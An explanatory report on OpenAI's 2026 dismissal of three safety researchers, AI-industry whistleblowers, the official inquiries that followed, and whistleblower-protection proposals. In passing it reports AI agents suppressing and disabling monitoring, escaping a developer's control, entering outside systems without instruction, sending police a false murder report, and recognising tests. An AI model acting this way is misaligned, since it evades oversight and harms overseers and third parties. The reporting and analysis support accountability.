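OpenAI has defended the three dismissals together, but the researchers say it gave them different reasons. The table compares their accounts, as KJZZ and Hindustan Times report them, with OpenAI's public comments.

| Researcher | Reason the researcher says OpenAI gave | Researcher's answer | OpenAI's comment on that reason |
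|---|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak | He communicated with METR in the wrong way and used "unsanctioned channels", including disappearing messages | Talking to METR was his job, and nobody told him which message was wrong | Signal was not an approved channel, but using it was not the sole reason |
| Mikita Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations and used disappearing messages; he took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property | He never shared intellectual property, and he had permission to discuss the proposal with Greenblatt | The same comment about Signal |
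| Jasmine Wang | She repeatedly accessed an executive's email | She had asked OpenAI to remove her access almost a year earlier; she opened one sensitive email by mistake, reported it at once and shared nothing | OpenAI had no problem with the access itself |

All three say OpenAI never told them in writing what information they were accused of mishandling. OpenAI told NPR that the researchers had broken policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group.

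Wang's dismissal is the hardest to explain from OpenAI's statements. The first statement cited policies on "accessing and handling" sensitive information, which seemed to fit her case. But if her access was not a problem, OpenAI must have objected to what she did with something she read, or to something else. Its research leaders also promised to be "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes, and if Wang's account is complete, opening one email and reporting it was surely such a mistake.

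For Korbak and Balesni, it matters whether OpenAI is accusing them of leaking a secret or of using the wrong app. Its investigators apparently suspected that an employee had told Greenblatt about Astra's design and that Greenblatt had then told The Information. Greenblatt denied being the source of any leak to the publication and said he never shares confidential information with reporters. Redwood and METR, which has since hired him, said they take confidentiality seriously. OpenAI has published no evidence that anyone gave Greenblatt a secret without permission or that he passed one to a journalist. Anyone who knew how Astra worked could have been the article's source.

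The evidence that they used Signal is much stronger. Korbak acknowledges writing to Greenblatt on the app, and neither he nor Balesni disputes that messages were set to disappear. Korbak called the setting a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley. An employer can reasonably object to it, because it prevents anyone from checking later what an employee told an outsider. But people with nothing to hide commonly use it too, so it is weak evidence of a leak, and the researchers can't use the deleted messages to clear themselves.

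### Was safety advocacy the cause?

Balesni wrote that OpenAI had fired the three researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak thought he was fired because he had warned for months that the company was losing its ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

OpenAI had tolerated a good deal of public criticism from the three researchers. Mowshowitz quotes several examples on his blog, thezvi. Balesni, identifying himself as an OpenAI employee, had written that AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. Korbak had posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and "very happy" that he was allowed to say so. Pachocki signed the same open letter as Wang and remained chief scientist. These examples make it unlikely that the company dismissed people simply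 for calling AI dangerous.

But their recent advocacy threatened OpenAI's interests more directly. Balesni wanted the company to give up a type of design that could make its models more powerful, and Korbak wanted outsiders to see more of its records. Executives may have sincerely suspected a leak, found mainly breaches of policy, and treated the three researchers more harshly because they had become inconvenient. In that case, both the breaches and the advocacy would help explain the dismissals.

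The best test would be how OpenAI treated other employees who did the same things. Its security team questioned other people too, but no public account describes what they had done or whether OpenAI punished them. If many researchers used Signal with outsiders and only the most outspoken lost their jobs, the rule would look like a pretext. The researchers' explanation would be much weaker if OpenAI had also dismissed engineers with no interest in safety for similar breaches.

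OpenAI says it generally keeps employment matters private. That is a reasonable ground for not arguing with former employees on social media, but it doesn't explain why the company would withhold the findings from the people it dismissed. Balesni publicly invited OpenAI to write to the three with any specific concerns. A private letter naming the messages, dates and policies would make no secrets public, and would let each of them answer the accusation.

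### The dismissals of 2024

OpenAI had dismissed safety researchers over alleged leaks before. In April 2024 it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov after an internal investigation, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*, which noted it was unclear what they had supposedly leaked. Aschenbrenner worked on the superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. Izmailov had also worked on that team before moving to reasoning research.

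Aschenbrenner later gave his version in a podcast interview, which Mowshowitz summarised in *OpenAI #8*. He had written a memo warning that OpenAI needed to protect its models and research from espionage. He shared it with the board after a major security incident, and he said HR formally warned him for doing so. The company also asked him about his loyalty in interviews before his dismissal. Mowshowitz cautioned that this was only Aschenbrenner's side, though OpenAI had not replied after more than a week.

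Aschenbrenner's alleged leak was a brainstorming document that he had shared with three outside researchers and considered harmless. He disputed only whether it was sensitive, which anyone with the document could try to judge. In the 2026 case, Korbak says OpenAI never told him which conversation it objected to. Mowshowitz suggests that OpenAI may have withheld this detail because giving Aschenbrenner a specific reason had made the company look worse, though this is speculation.

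Much less is public about Izmailov, so the 2024 dismissals add only one detailed account to the three from 2026. All four accounts include an internal warning, contact with outside researchers or an executive's email, and a dismissal over information. This pattern could reflect a habit of punishing critics, but it could also arise if OpenAI applies a confidentiality rule fairly, since safety researchers often have professional reasons to talk to outsiders and so have more chances to break the rule than most engineers.

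### Was contact with METR legally protected?

Before any of the three had spoken publicly, Charlie Bullock of LawAI, which studies AI law, explained why whistleblower law might not help them. Nolan quotes him as saying that whistleblowers in California are generally protected from dismissal when they tell the government, law enforcement or someone inside the company, but not when they tell a private organisation or the press. Bullock knew of no law that protected disclosures to outside safety groups and thought there probably shouldn't be one. He reserved judgment on the dismissals until more was known.

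Bullock's reading matches California's two main statutes, but he assumed that the researchers had disclosed something to an outside group on their own initiative. Korbak says that OpenAI assigned him to talk to METR. If Korbak stayed within that assignment, the accusation of improper contact is wrong.

Explaining log files to an investigator, as OpenAI had asked Korbak to do, would not by itself make him a legally protected whistleblower. The law protects employees who report certain wrongdoing or dangers, and an explanation of log files usually isn't that kind of report. Since most OpenAI staff work at will, the company could treat Korbak unfairly for carrying out the assignment without necessarily breaking whistleblower law.

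His assignment, to help investigate the Hugging Face attack, also had limits. It may not have covered Astra's design, and OpenAI may have expected him to keep the discussion on its own Slack. The most useful records would be his written instructions, any communication rules METR had accepted, and messages showing whether his managers knew about Signal. If they knew and let him continue, it would be unreasonable to call Signal unsanctioned afterwards.

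The researchers' warnings inside OpenAI might give them a better legal claim than their contact with METR. Korbak says he spent months raising concerns about monitorability, and Balesni took his proposal to an executive and a board member. According to Bullock's summary, the law can protect internal disclosures. The researchers would still need to connect their warnings to a breach of law or, under SB 53, to a specific catastrophic danger. That could be difficult for Balesni, because he was arguing against a design that companies might adopt in future.

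If they could do that and show that the warnings contributed to the dismissals, OpenAI would need to defend itself in court with the evidence from its leak investigation, which it has not disclosed so far.

### Will employees still speak to evaluators?

None of the three is reported to have accused OpenAI of hiding a test result. According to Nolan, Bloomberg reported that at least some of the information in the investigation concerned the company's architecture. METR had published its findings on Hugging Face about a month before the dismissals.

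OpenAI has also continued to publish unfavourable findings about how well AI models can be monitored. In early October it reported that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. About a month later it published research showing that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). On the public evidence, the dispute is about secrets, trust and possible retaliation, and there is no basis for calling it suppression of an evaluation.

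The case still affects how much evaluators can learn. An outsider who reads a company's logs needs someone to explain what the records mean and where other records might be. Korbak did this when METR and Redwood investigated the Hugging Face attack. If his successor does not know which conversations led to Korbak's dismissal, the safest choice is to answer only the question asked. An evaluator could then miss a discarded test that the successor was free to mention.

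Korbak told The Wall Street Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. He did not name them, and he has an interest in making this claim. Mowshowitz observed that current OpenAI employees had not commented on the case. They may be silent out of fear, out of loyalty, or because they don't know enough about the investigation to take a side.

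Clear rules would help more than general assurances. In October, Anthropic told its employees to share information with METR except in certain categories it considered especially likely to leak, such as model architectures. An engineer there can therefore assume she may answer a question about a test unless it falls into one of those categories. The agreements OpenAI announced in November instead limit which employees some evaluators may speak to. Approved employees are in a clearer position than Korbak was, but everyone else has good reason to stay silent.

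### Congress and the California lawsuit

After the first report, Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, wrote that OpenAI appeared to be "firing whistleblowers" and promised to demand information. On 10 August, he had led dozens of members of Congress in asking the company about its security failures. He found its answers too limited, according to a September release, *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026).

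Casar calls the three researchers whistleblowers, which is awkward because they insist that they disclosed no secrets outside OpenAI. The warnings they gave inside the company are a better reason to use the word.

*OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty House Democrats wrote to Sam Altman at the end of October, asking him to protect OpenAI's whistleblowers and to keep the company's pause on its models in place until independent oversight existed. Such a letter puts public pressure on a company but has no legal force. A congressional committee, however, could subpoena the results of the leak investigation.

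California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI in the week of the dismissals as part of an inquiry into security incidents, and sued the company on 16 November. The opening paragraphs of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* concern agents that escaped OpenAI's control and do not mention the three researchers. Bonta alleges that OpenAI's culture put growth and rapid development ahead of safety, so his lawyers might have reason to seek records of how it treated employees who objected. He also accuses the company of answering earlier subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. No lawsuit or formal complaint by Korbak, Balesni or Wang had become public by December 2026.

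## What happens after an insider speaks?

OpenAI dismissed three researchers who had pressed it on safety. Anthropic responded more warmly to Jacob Coxon, who resigned in September 2026 and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed, according to *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, a Wall Street Journal profile republished by Hindustan Times.

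The table compares the outcomes of ten disclosures. "Presumed" marks something that followed a disclosure when nobody has shown that the disclosure caused it.

| Insider and subject | Channel | Company's response | Official action | Change in practice | What became of the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timnit Gebru, language-model paper, 2020 | Email to colleagues, then the press | Google ended her employment and called it a resignation | None known | Google promised a simpler publication review after an inquiry into her departure | Founded a research institute |
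| Satrajit Chatterjee, chip design, 2020–22 | Internal complaints, then a lawsuit | Google warned him, then dismissed him | A judge tentatively let his claims proceed | None known | Was still suing Google at the last report |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, OpenAI's exit terms and safety, 2024 | Press and an open letter | OpenAI apologised for the exit terms | None known; other insiders complained to the SEC | OpenAI dropped the threat to vested equity after press reports (his influence is presumed) | Runs the AI Futures Project |
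| Shane Jones, Copilot Designer, 2023–24 | Internal reports, LinkedIn, Congress, a regulator and the press | Microsoft told him to remove his open letter | None known | Microsoft blocked several prompts (presumed) | Not reported |
| Tom Cunningham, OpenAI's economic research, 2025 | Parting message that reached the press | OpenAI denied suppressing research | None known | None known | Joined METR |
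| Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, children's safety at Meta, 2025 | Senate testimony | Meta denied suppressing research | Senate hearing | None known | Had already left Meta |
| Two OpenAI employees, monitoring of tests, 2026 | Internal emails that a newspaper later saw | Executives put the release schedule first | None known | None, according to the employees | Anonymous |
| Reuters' sources, German wiki, 2026 | Press | OpenAI acknowledged the incident | Congress had already asked about similar cases | OpenAI adopted a procedure for publishing incidents (presumed) | Anonymous |
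| Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, safety at OpenAI, 2026 | Internal warnings, then an open letter after their dismissal | OpenAI said it had dismissed them for mishandling information | House Democrats asked OpenAI to protect whistleblowers | None known | Lost their jobs |
| Jacob Coxon, the AI race, 2026 | Posts on X, then testimony | Amodei largely agreed with him | Proposals in Congress (some presumed) and a New York City hearing | Executives called for a slowdown (presumed) | Became a prominent advocate of regulation |

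A company can't dismiss someone who has already left, so the milder responses to Kokotajlo, Cunningham and Coxon do not show how their employers would have treated them if they had stayed. The five people in the table whom Google or OpenAI removed had all raised concerns internally under their own names.

Companies responded fastest when the press reported a complaint and the remedy was easy. OpenAI began releasing former staff from their non-disparagement agreements six days after Vox reported the terms. Microsoft blocked some of Jones's prompts only after CNBC published his story. Publishing an unwelcome finding is harder for a company. OpenAI came closest to doing this when it released six other incident reports after Reuters' article about the wiki, but outside researchers had already found the wiki edits.

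### The Senate hearing of September 2024

On 17 September 2024 a US Senate subcommittee questioned four people with inside experience of AI companies. The witnesses listed in Hendrix (2024), *Transcript*, were Helen Toner, who had been on OpenAI's board; Margaret Mitchell, who had co-led Google's ethics team; William Saunders, who had been on OpenAI's technical staff; and David Evan Harris, who had worked at Meta.

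Richard Blumenthal, the Democratic senator who opened the hearing, told the witnesses that they had seen "firsthand how those companies dealt with safety issues". He recalled that Sam Altman had assured him in his office that there would be safeguards and testers to prevent the dangers. Blumenthal now believed companies were cutting corners because billions of dollars were at stake, and he feared Congress would act too late, as it had with social media. He and the Republican senator Josh Hawley already had a draft framework for regulating AI.

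Saunders testified that there were long periods when hundreds of OpenAI engineers could have bypassed access controls and stolen the company's most advanced models, including GPT-4. An investigator could check a claim like that against security records, but couldn't check a forecast about future AI that way.

The hearing put such claims on the public record, but two years later there was still no federal AI safety law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act eight months after the hearing. The witnesses may have helped build support for the bill, but this is an assumption.

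### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, announced his resignation from Anthropic on X on 8 September 2026. He had worked on pretraining for three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, the last four months at Anthropic. He wrote that AI's developers "earnestly believe" it could wipe out humanity before the decade is over. His post drew more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*.

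The Anthropic researcher who quit made a narrower accusation than many headlines suggested. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that the researcher thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, but did not call it fake. He said researchers could see the dangers but carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies should not be making this decision alone.

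Mint reports that Coxon told Axios he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors. He worried about what would happen as the race intensified, because people under pressure "have to cut corners". He said that models had become harder to monitor and now routinely recognised when someone was testing them.

Axios called Coxon a whistleblower in the headline of its interview (Mills, 2026, in *Scoop*). He rejects the label because he did not reveal company secrets. In his view, he repeated in public what AI researchers say to one another in private. He did not accuse either company of withholding a particular test result, so his case is evidence about how people receive a general warning.

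Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives': former Anthropic researcher quits in alarm* (2026) reported that Anthropic did not immediately comment. But two current employees supported the former researcher. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He said the company was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning a way to ensure that AI far more capable than people acts as its developers intend. Samuel Marks, another employee, wrote that human extinction could happen in the next few years, according to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026).

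These replies show that Anthropic's staff could publicly predict catastrophe and say that the company had no solution, but not how Anthropic would treat an employee who published an unfavourable score from an unreleased model. Amodei could agree with much of what Coxon said without admitting that Anthropic had hidden anything.

Within days of Coxon's resignation, Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk said that AI development needed to slow down (KSAT, *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council*, 2026). This timing does not prove that Coxon changed their minds. Amodei had already signed the July open letter on controlling the pace of AI. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had voiced concern on the Sunday before Coxon's post (Deutscher, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion*, 2026). The attack on Hugging Face had also embarrassed OpenAI that summer. Coxon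 probably had more effect on when the executives spoke than on what they believed.

### How Congress and New York City responded to Coxon

Dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, called for urgent action after Coxon's post, Solender reports. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session on AI. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar promised a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Representative Ted Lieu promoted a bill he had already introduced with a Republican, which would require developers to build a "kill switch" that lets a human shut a system down. Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a bipartisan select committee.

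Republican leaders in the House showed no urgency. The House had only four more days in session before the November election, and Speaker Mike Johnson planned a vote on a narrow bill about data centres. Many Democrats said they would take up AI in 2027 if they won control of either chamber.

The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits the resignation with bringing together three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate on the same bill. This is the newspaper's own claim, and it writes in the subheading that Coxon "reignited" the push for a federal law, which implies that the push existed before him.

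On 5 October Coxon testified before the New York City Council at the request of its speaker, Julie Menin. He said it was "more likely than not that humanity loses control to these AIs", and that this could end in human extinction. He told the council that a kill switch might help in the short term, but that developers also needed to slow their work on the most advanced models (The Business Times, *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*). Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, testified remotely.

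OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to send representatives after Menin's office warned that it could subpoena them. According to The Indian Express' *NYC Council hearing on AI risks*, Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, said the company welcomed "smart regulation" and saw a role for state and local governments. He accepted that "getting this wrong has real consequences" and said Anthropic had to work relentlessly to reduce the risks. In the remarks reported, he did not address Coxon's charge that Anthropic had acted irresponsibly.

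Council members also asked OpenAI about the three researchers it had just dismissed. Morgan Dwyer, its head of policy development and operations, said she had not been involved and didn't know whether the company had fired them for sharing information. Dugan reports in *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails* that she said OpenAI had "strong internal policies" against retaliation. Having such policies does not show that the company followed them in this case.

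One of Menin's proposals would give whistleblowers a share of the fines that AI companies pay after reported violations. It could reward an employee who exposed an illegal system card, but Coxon would have received nothing for his resignation post because he did not report a violation.

### Did insiders prompt the inquiries of 2026?

Most of the official inquiries concerned incidents that the companies had already disclosed. Nolan notes that Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, subpoenaed OpenAI in the same week as the first reports of the three dismissals. The dismissals are therefore unlikely to have prompted the subpoena. No public evidence connects Bonta's inquiry to an insider's report, though a confidential tip could have contributed.

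The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) investigated both OpenAI and Anthropic. Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July, so neither Coxon's resignation nor the dismissals could have started it. The FTC subpoenaed both companies and about two weeks later, in October, sought testimony from Anthropic executives, according to UA.News' *US FTC seeks testimony from Anthropic executives*. An FTC spokesperson confirmed to the news outlet The Hill that the agency had requested this testimony, but the agency did not confirm whether it had made a similar request to OpenAI.

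The FTC said it was concerned about possible harm to consumers. Anthropic and OpenAI had reported cases in which their agents entered other organisations' systems without human instruction. Anthropic had also disclosed that one of its models sent Philadelphia police a false murder report in July. The agency could ask many questions based on disclosures like these without an insider's help.

Insiders had more influence in Congress. Blumenthal used an unnamed employee's remark in his September letter, and the House Democrats who wrote to Altman in October were responding directly to the dismissals. Casar's first letter to OpenAI, in August, instead followed the company's announcement about Hugging Face.

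| Inquiry or request | Main subject | Did insiders prompt it? |
|---|---|---|
| California attorney general | Security incidents at OpenAI | No public evidence |
| FTC | Possible consumer harm by OpenAI and Anthropic | No public evidence, and it began before the autumn disclosures |
| Casar's August letter | OpenAI's security failures | No, it followed a company announcement |
| Blumenthal's September letter | OpenAI's safeguards and Astra | In part; it quoted an employee |
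| House Democrats' October letter | Treatment of whistleblowers and OpenAI's pause | Yes, in part |

### Why some people distrust insiders' warnings

People who resign in protest are not a representative sample of their colleagues. Suppose 10 of Norvane's 100 safety researchers think its testing is reckless. Over a year, five of those 10 resign, and so do three of the other 90. A journalist who interviews everyone who left will hear the accusation from five of eight people, or 63%, although only 10% of the original researchers believed it.

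But the people who stay are a selected group too. Some need their employer to sponsor a visa and others are waiting for shares to vest, so their silence does not mean they disagree. Hubinger and Marks showed that at least some current Anthropic employees shared Coxon's fears. Selection matters most when someone claims that a view is common inside a company, and hardly matters for a document or test result that someone else can check.

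Dramatic forecasts can damage a speaker's credibility. A senior House Democrat told Solender that Coxon was wrong and that people who bring "extreme predictions like that" usually undermine themselves. The lawmaker still wanted Congress to understand AI better and supported a select committee, but insisted on anonymity, which insiders often request for similar reasons.

Readers cannot ask anonymous sources what they personally saw. This weakened Axios' November report on unreleased models, even though it drew on more than two dozen people. A post on the partisan site Freedom Bunker introduced the report as another round of "AI FUD", short for fear, uncertainty and doubt. Records can make up for anonymity. The New York Times saw the OpenAI employees' emails about monitoring, and anyone could examine the agents' edits on the German wiki. The anonymous post about Llama 4 included no comparable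 records.

Another suspicion is that frightening claims help to sell AI, because investors may conclude that a model that might be able to destroy humanity could also make a great deal of money. Companies have publicised such dangers themselves, and Fortune notes that sceptics see this as a way to make their products seem all-powerful. Coxon resigned as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, but he insisted that his warning was not a "marketing stunt".

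Deutscher quotes Azeem Azhar, an investor and researcher, who wrote that if Anthropic was intellectually honest, the risk should appear in its S-1, the document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares. Anthropic's filing named cyberattacks, the development of biological weapons and mass government surveillance among the risks of AI, according to UA.News. This is some evidence that its warnings are more than advertising, because a company can face lawsuits over a misleading filing. It is weak evidence that Anthropic believes them, since lawyers usually list many unlikely risks to protect the company.

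Some supporters of faster AI development see Coxon's exit as part of a coordinated plot to win regulations that would favour the biggest companies. Freedom Bunker quotes David Sacks, who accused Anthropic's "safetyist" allies of wanting the government to control every AI model and chip. *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei* (Stan, 2026) reports that Moreno, a Republican senator, accused Amodei of an "alarmist approach" before the share sale.

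Coxon told The Wall Street Journal that he decided on his own to leave, then asked friends and members of the AI safety community for advice. Some of them worked at nonprofits with funders connected to effective altruism, a movement that promotes charitable giving and efforts to prevent an AI catastrophe. They quickly spread his statements. That is evidence of organised publicity, which most political campaigns use, but it doesn't show that anyone recruited him to resign or that he was wrong.

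Coxon's critics also have interests. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, said he admired Coxon's courage but questioned his claims and called predictions of armageddon irresponsible. Nvidia sells chips to AI developers, so a slowdown could reduce its sales.

Coxon's supporters can point out that he gave up his Anthropic shares by leaving. Employees must stay for six months before any shares vest, and he left after four, so he had no Anthropic shares whose value a frightening warning might increase. But he still had a financial interest in the industry because he owned shares in OpenAI, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. The shares he gave up were also ones he had not yet earned, whereas Kokotajlo risked about $1.7 million in shares he already had.

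A sacrifice is evidence that someone is sincere, though it doesn't show that they are right, particularly about a forecast. Kokotajlo's willingness to lose his shares made it more likely that he believed his story about Microsoft's tests in India, but Microsoft's later admission was much stronger evidence that it was true.

### What happened to 30 earlier whistleblowers

There is little systematic research on the harms whistleblowers suffer, and even less about AI companies. Beri and Baker studied 30 whistleblowers in other industries to help fill this gap. They chose the cases at random from lists published by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a US organisation that supports whistleblowers. They considered only cases from 1970 onwards and did not use Wikipedia for the facts of a case.

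The researchers recorded up to 58 facts about each case, including the person's job and education, the wrongdoing, the first and last people who received the report, and any retaliation. Each case usually took 90 to 180 minutes. They relied mainly on interviews, established news organisations and academic work, and they published their evidence for each judgement about motive. They preferred to leave a field empty when they were unsure.

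Many of their results are ranges because of the empty fields. Seventeen of the 30 people clearly suffered retaliation, and three other cases were unclear, so the true share in the sample is between 57% (if none of the three did) and 67% (if all three did).

| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Suffered retaliation of any kind | 57–67% |
| Suffered harassment | 27–37% |
| Lost a job unjustly | 20–30% |
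| Received death threats | 13–23% |
| Whistleblowing harmed their career | 43–57% |
| Whistleblowing helped their career | 17–30% |
| Whistleblowing had little or no effect on their career | 23–40% |
| Had a financial motive, usually alongside others | 27% |
| Had to overcome fear of retaliation | 43–83% |
| Had to overcome doubt that anyone would act | 40–83% |
| Had to overcome social pressure | 47–77% |

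Most of these whistleblowers worked for large organisations, and the median employer had about 38,000 staff. Government bodies accounted for 43% of the cases. At least two-thirds of the whistleblowers first reported the wrongdoing within a year of discovering it. In the 19 cases where the wrongdoing was ongoing and had a known end date, it lasted a median of about three years.

The study cannot show how often whistleblowing works because, as Beri and Baker acknowledge, their sample contains only successful reports. If 100 engineers complained and two became famous after their companies changed what they were doing, the lists would probably include those two and omit the other 98. Fame could also distort the retaliation figure, because a dismissal is more newsworthy than a manager thanking an employee and fixing the problem. But the lists would also omit people whose employers frightened them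 into silence, so the figure could be too high or too low.

The 30 cases would be too few for a precise estimate of the retaliation rate even if they were a random sample of all whistleblowers. The 17 clear cases of retaliation make up 57% of the total, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 39% to 73%. Nearly three-quarters of the 30 cases were in the United States. The study supports the claim that retaliation is a serious risk, but it does not provide a reliable estimate of how likely an engineer at an AI company is to face it.

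A 2010 study of 26 pharmaceutical whistleblowers by Kesselheim and colleagues, which Beri and Baker cite, found that half reported stress-related health problems such as panic attacks and insomnia. All of them had filed lawsuits under the False Claims Act and stood to gain money, but their most common motives were integrity, justice and altruism. The sample is small and specialised, and years of litigation may have caused some of the stress.

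### Rewards, anonymity and an office to receive reports

Beri and Baker use their findings to design a government office for AI whistleblowers. They make ten recommendations:

- pay whistleblowers a large percentage of the resulting fine;
- set fines high enough to outweigh what a company gains by breaking the law;
- forbid retaliation;
- offer witness protection when someone threatens violence;
- accept anonymous reports, through a lawyer or an online platform;
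- protect whistleblowers' identities from hackers;
- give the office enough staff and money;
- publicise it through press releases and mandatory training;
- build trust in it, for example with public endorsements from officials and industry leaders;
- advise people who are unsure whether they have found a violation.

Beri and Baker base their case for rewards more on economic theory, experiments and the SEC's record than on the 30 cases. Money was a motive in about a quarter of the cases, but only four people had used a procedure that could have paid them. The SEC's whistleblower programme recovered more than $4 billion in penalties between 2010 and 2023, and pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fine. Beri and Baker suggest a higher share for AI if fines are not large enough, because employees may be giving up very well-paid careers.

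The reward should still be smaller than the fine. If a $1 million fine earned the whistleblower $1.2 million, the company and the whistleblower could agree to break the law, report it and split the extra $200,000.

Rewards might attract false reports or weaken people's moral reasons for speaking. Beri and Baker accept that the experimental evidence on whether rewards weaken moral reasons is mixed. They think an office can manage false reports if it rejects them reliably, but that takes staff. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year, and a team of only 30 to 50 people sorted them. It paid awards to 47 people that year.

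Anonymity can make retaliation harder, but it may not last. All four people in the sample who sought anonymity received it at first, but two later lost it. At an AI company, an unsigned report about an obscure test could still reveal its author if only three people had seen the result.

A reward set as a percentage of a small fine may also be too little to offset what an insider could lose. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for a violation of SB 53. If the state paid 30% of that to Ines, and her report had a one-in-five chance of leading to the maximum fine, her expected reward would be $60,000. Even a 5% chance that the company would cancel her $2 million in Norvane shares would mean an expected loss of $100,000.
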